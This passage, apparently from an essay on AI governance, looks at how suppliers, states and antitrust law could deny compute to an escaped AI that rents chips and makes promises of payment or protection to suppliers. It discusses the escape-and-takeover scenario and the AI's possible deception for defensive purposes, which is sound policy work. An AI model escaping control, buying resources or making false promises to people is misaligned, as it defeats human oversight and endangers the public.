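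Immediate penalties work better than delayed ones. A supplier that would forfeit a deposit it has already paid, or whose machines the police could seize tomorrow, faces a loss now rather than over the next ten years. Suppliers also have no more reason to trust the AI's offers of protection than its promises to pay later, since it could break either once it no longer needed people.

### Who does the punishing

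Greif notes that as states grew, they took over the guilds' work. English kings enforced embargoes on behalf of their merchants. A state can also solve several of the problems above, because it can seize machines, recover payments and imprison owners, even at firms outside the coalition. A prosecutor loses no customers by bringing a case. Levenstein and Suslow cite three years of American cartel cases that led to over $2 billion in fines and more than 162 years of prison time, so governments are willing to punish firms for secret agreements when they can prove them.

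A state's threats are weakest against the suppliers it depends on. A government might fine one of the ten or so large cloud companies $130 million without much hesitation, but it would hardly switch the company off if hospitals and ministries used the same data centres. The fine would therefore have to be large enough to deter on its own. States also have no prosecutor above them. If one country sheltered a supplier, the others would have to decide, as the German towns did with Bremen, whether excluding that country was worth the harm to themselves.

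Private agreements may be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the closely related case of AI companies that agree to stop developing their models. American law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output "per se", without hearing the justification. The Supreme Court has also rejected safety as an excuse. When engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the court called this an attack on the basic policy of the law.

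Felstead sees little legal risk when each company decides for itself to pause, and a good deal when companies sign a formal agreement. The risk is in between when each company has a separate contract with the same auditor. The commitments, checks and penalties for defection that would make a pause work would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. A signed agreement with fines would give such plaintiffs much stronger evidence. Even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court and risk paying three times the damages.

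Refusing to supply an escaped AI is easier to defend under antitrust law than a general pause, because ordinary customers lose nothing and might even find more chips to rent. The supplier that the coalition punishes is the most likely to sue. Competitors that jointly cut off a rival from chips and customers are boycotting it, and American courts have sometimes condemned such boycotts per se. American antitrust law triples damages, so members that destroyed a $20 million firm might have to pay it $60 million. A member that knew this would hesitate to join the punishment, and a supplier tempted by the AI could count on that hesitation.

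A law would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution for a pause, though he sees no sign that it is coming soon. For an escaped AI, the law would have to be in force beforehand, because a coalition that first asked its lawyers about antitrust when the AI started looking for chips would probably still be waiting for an answer after the AI's first month of renting them.
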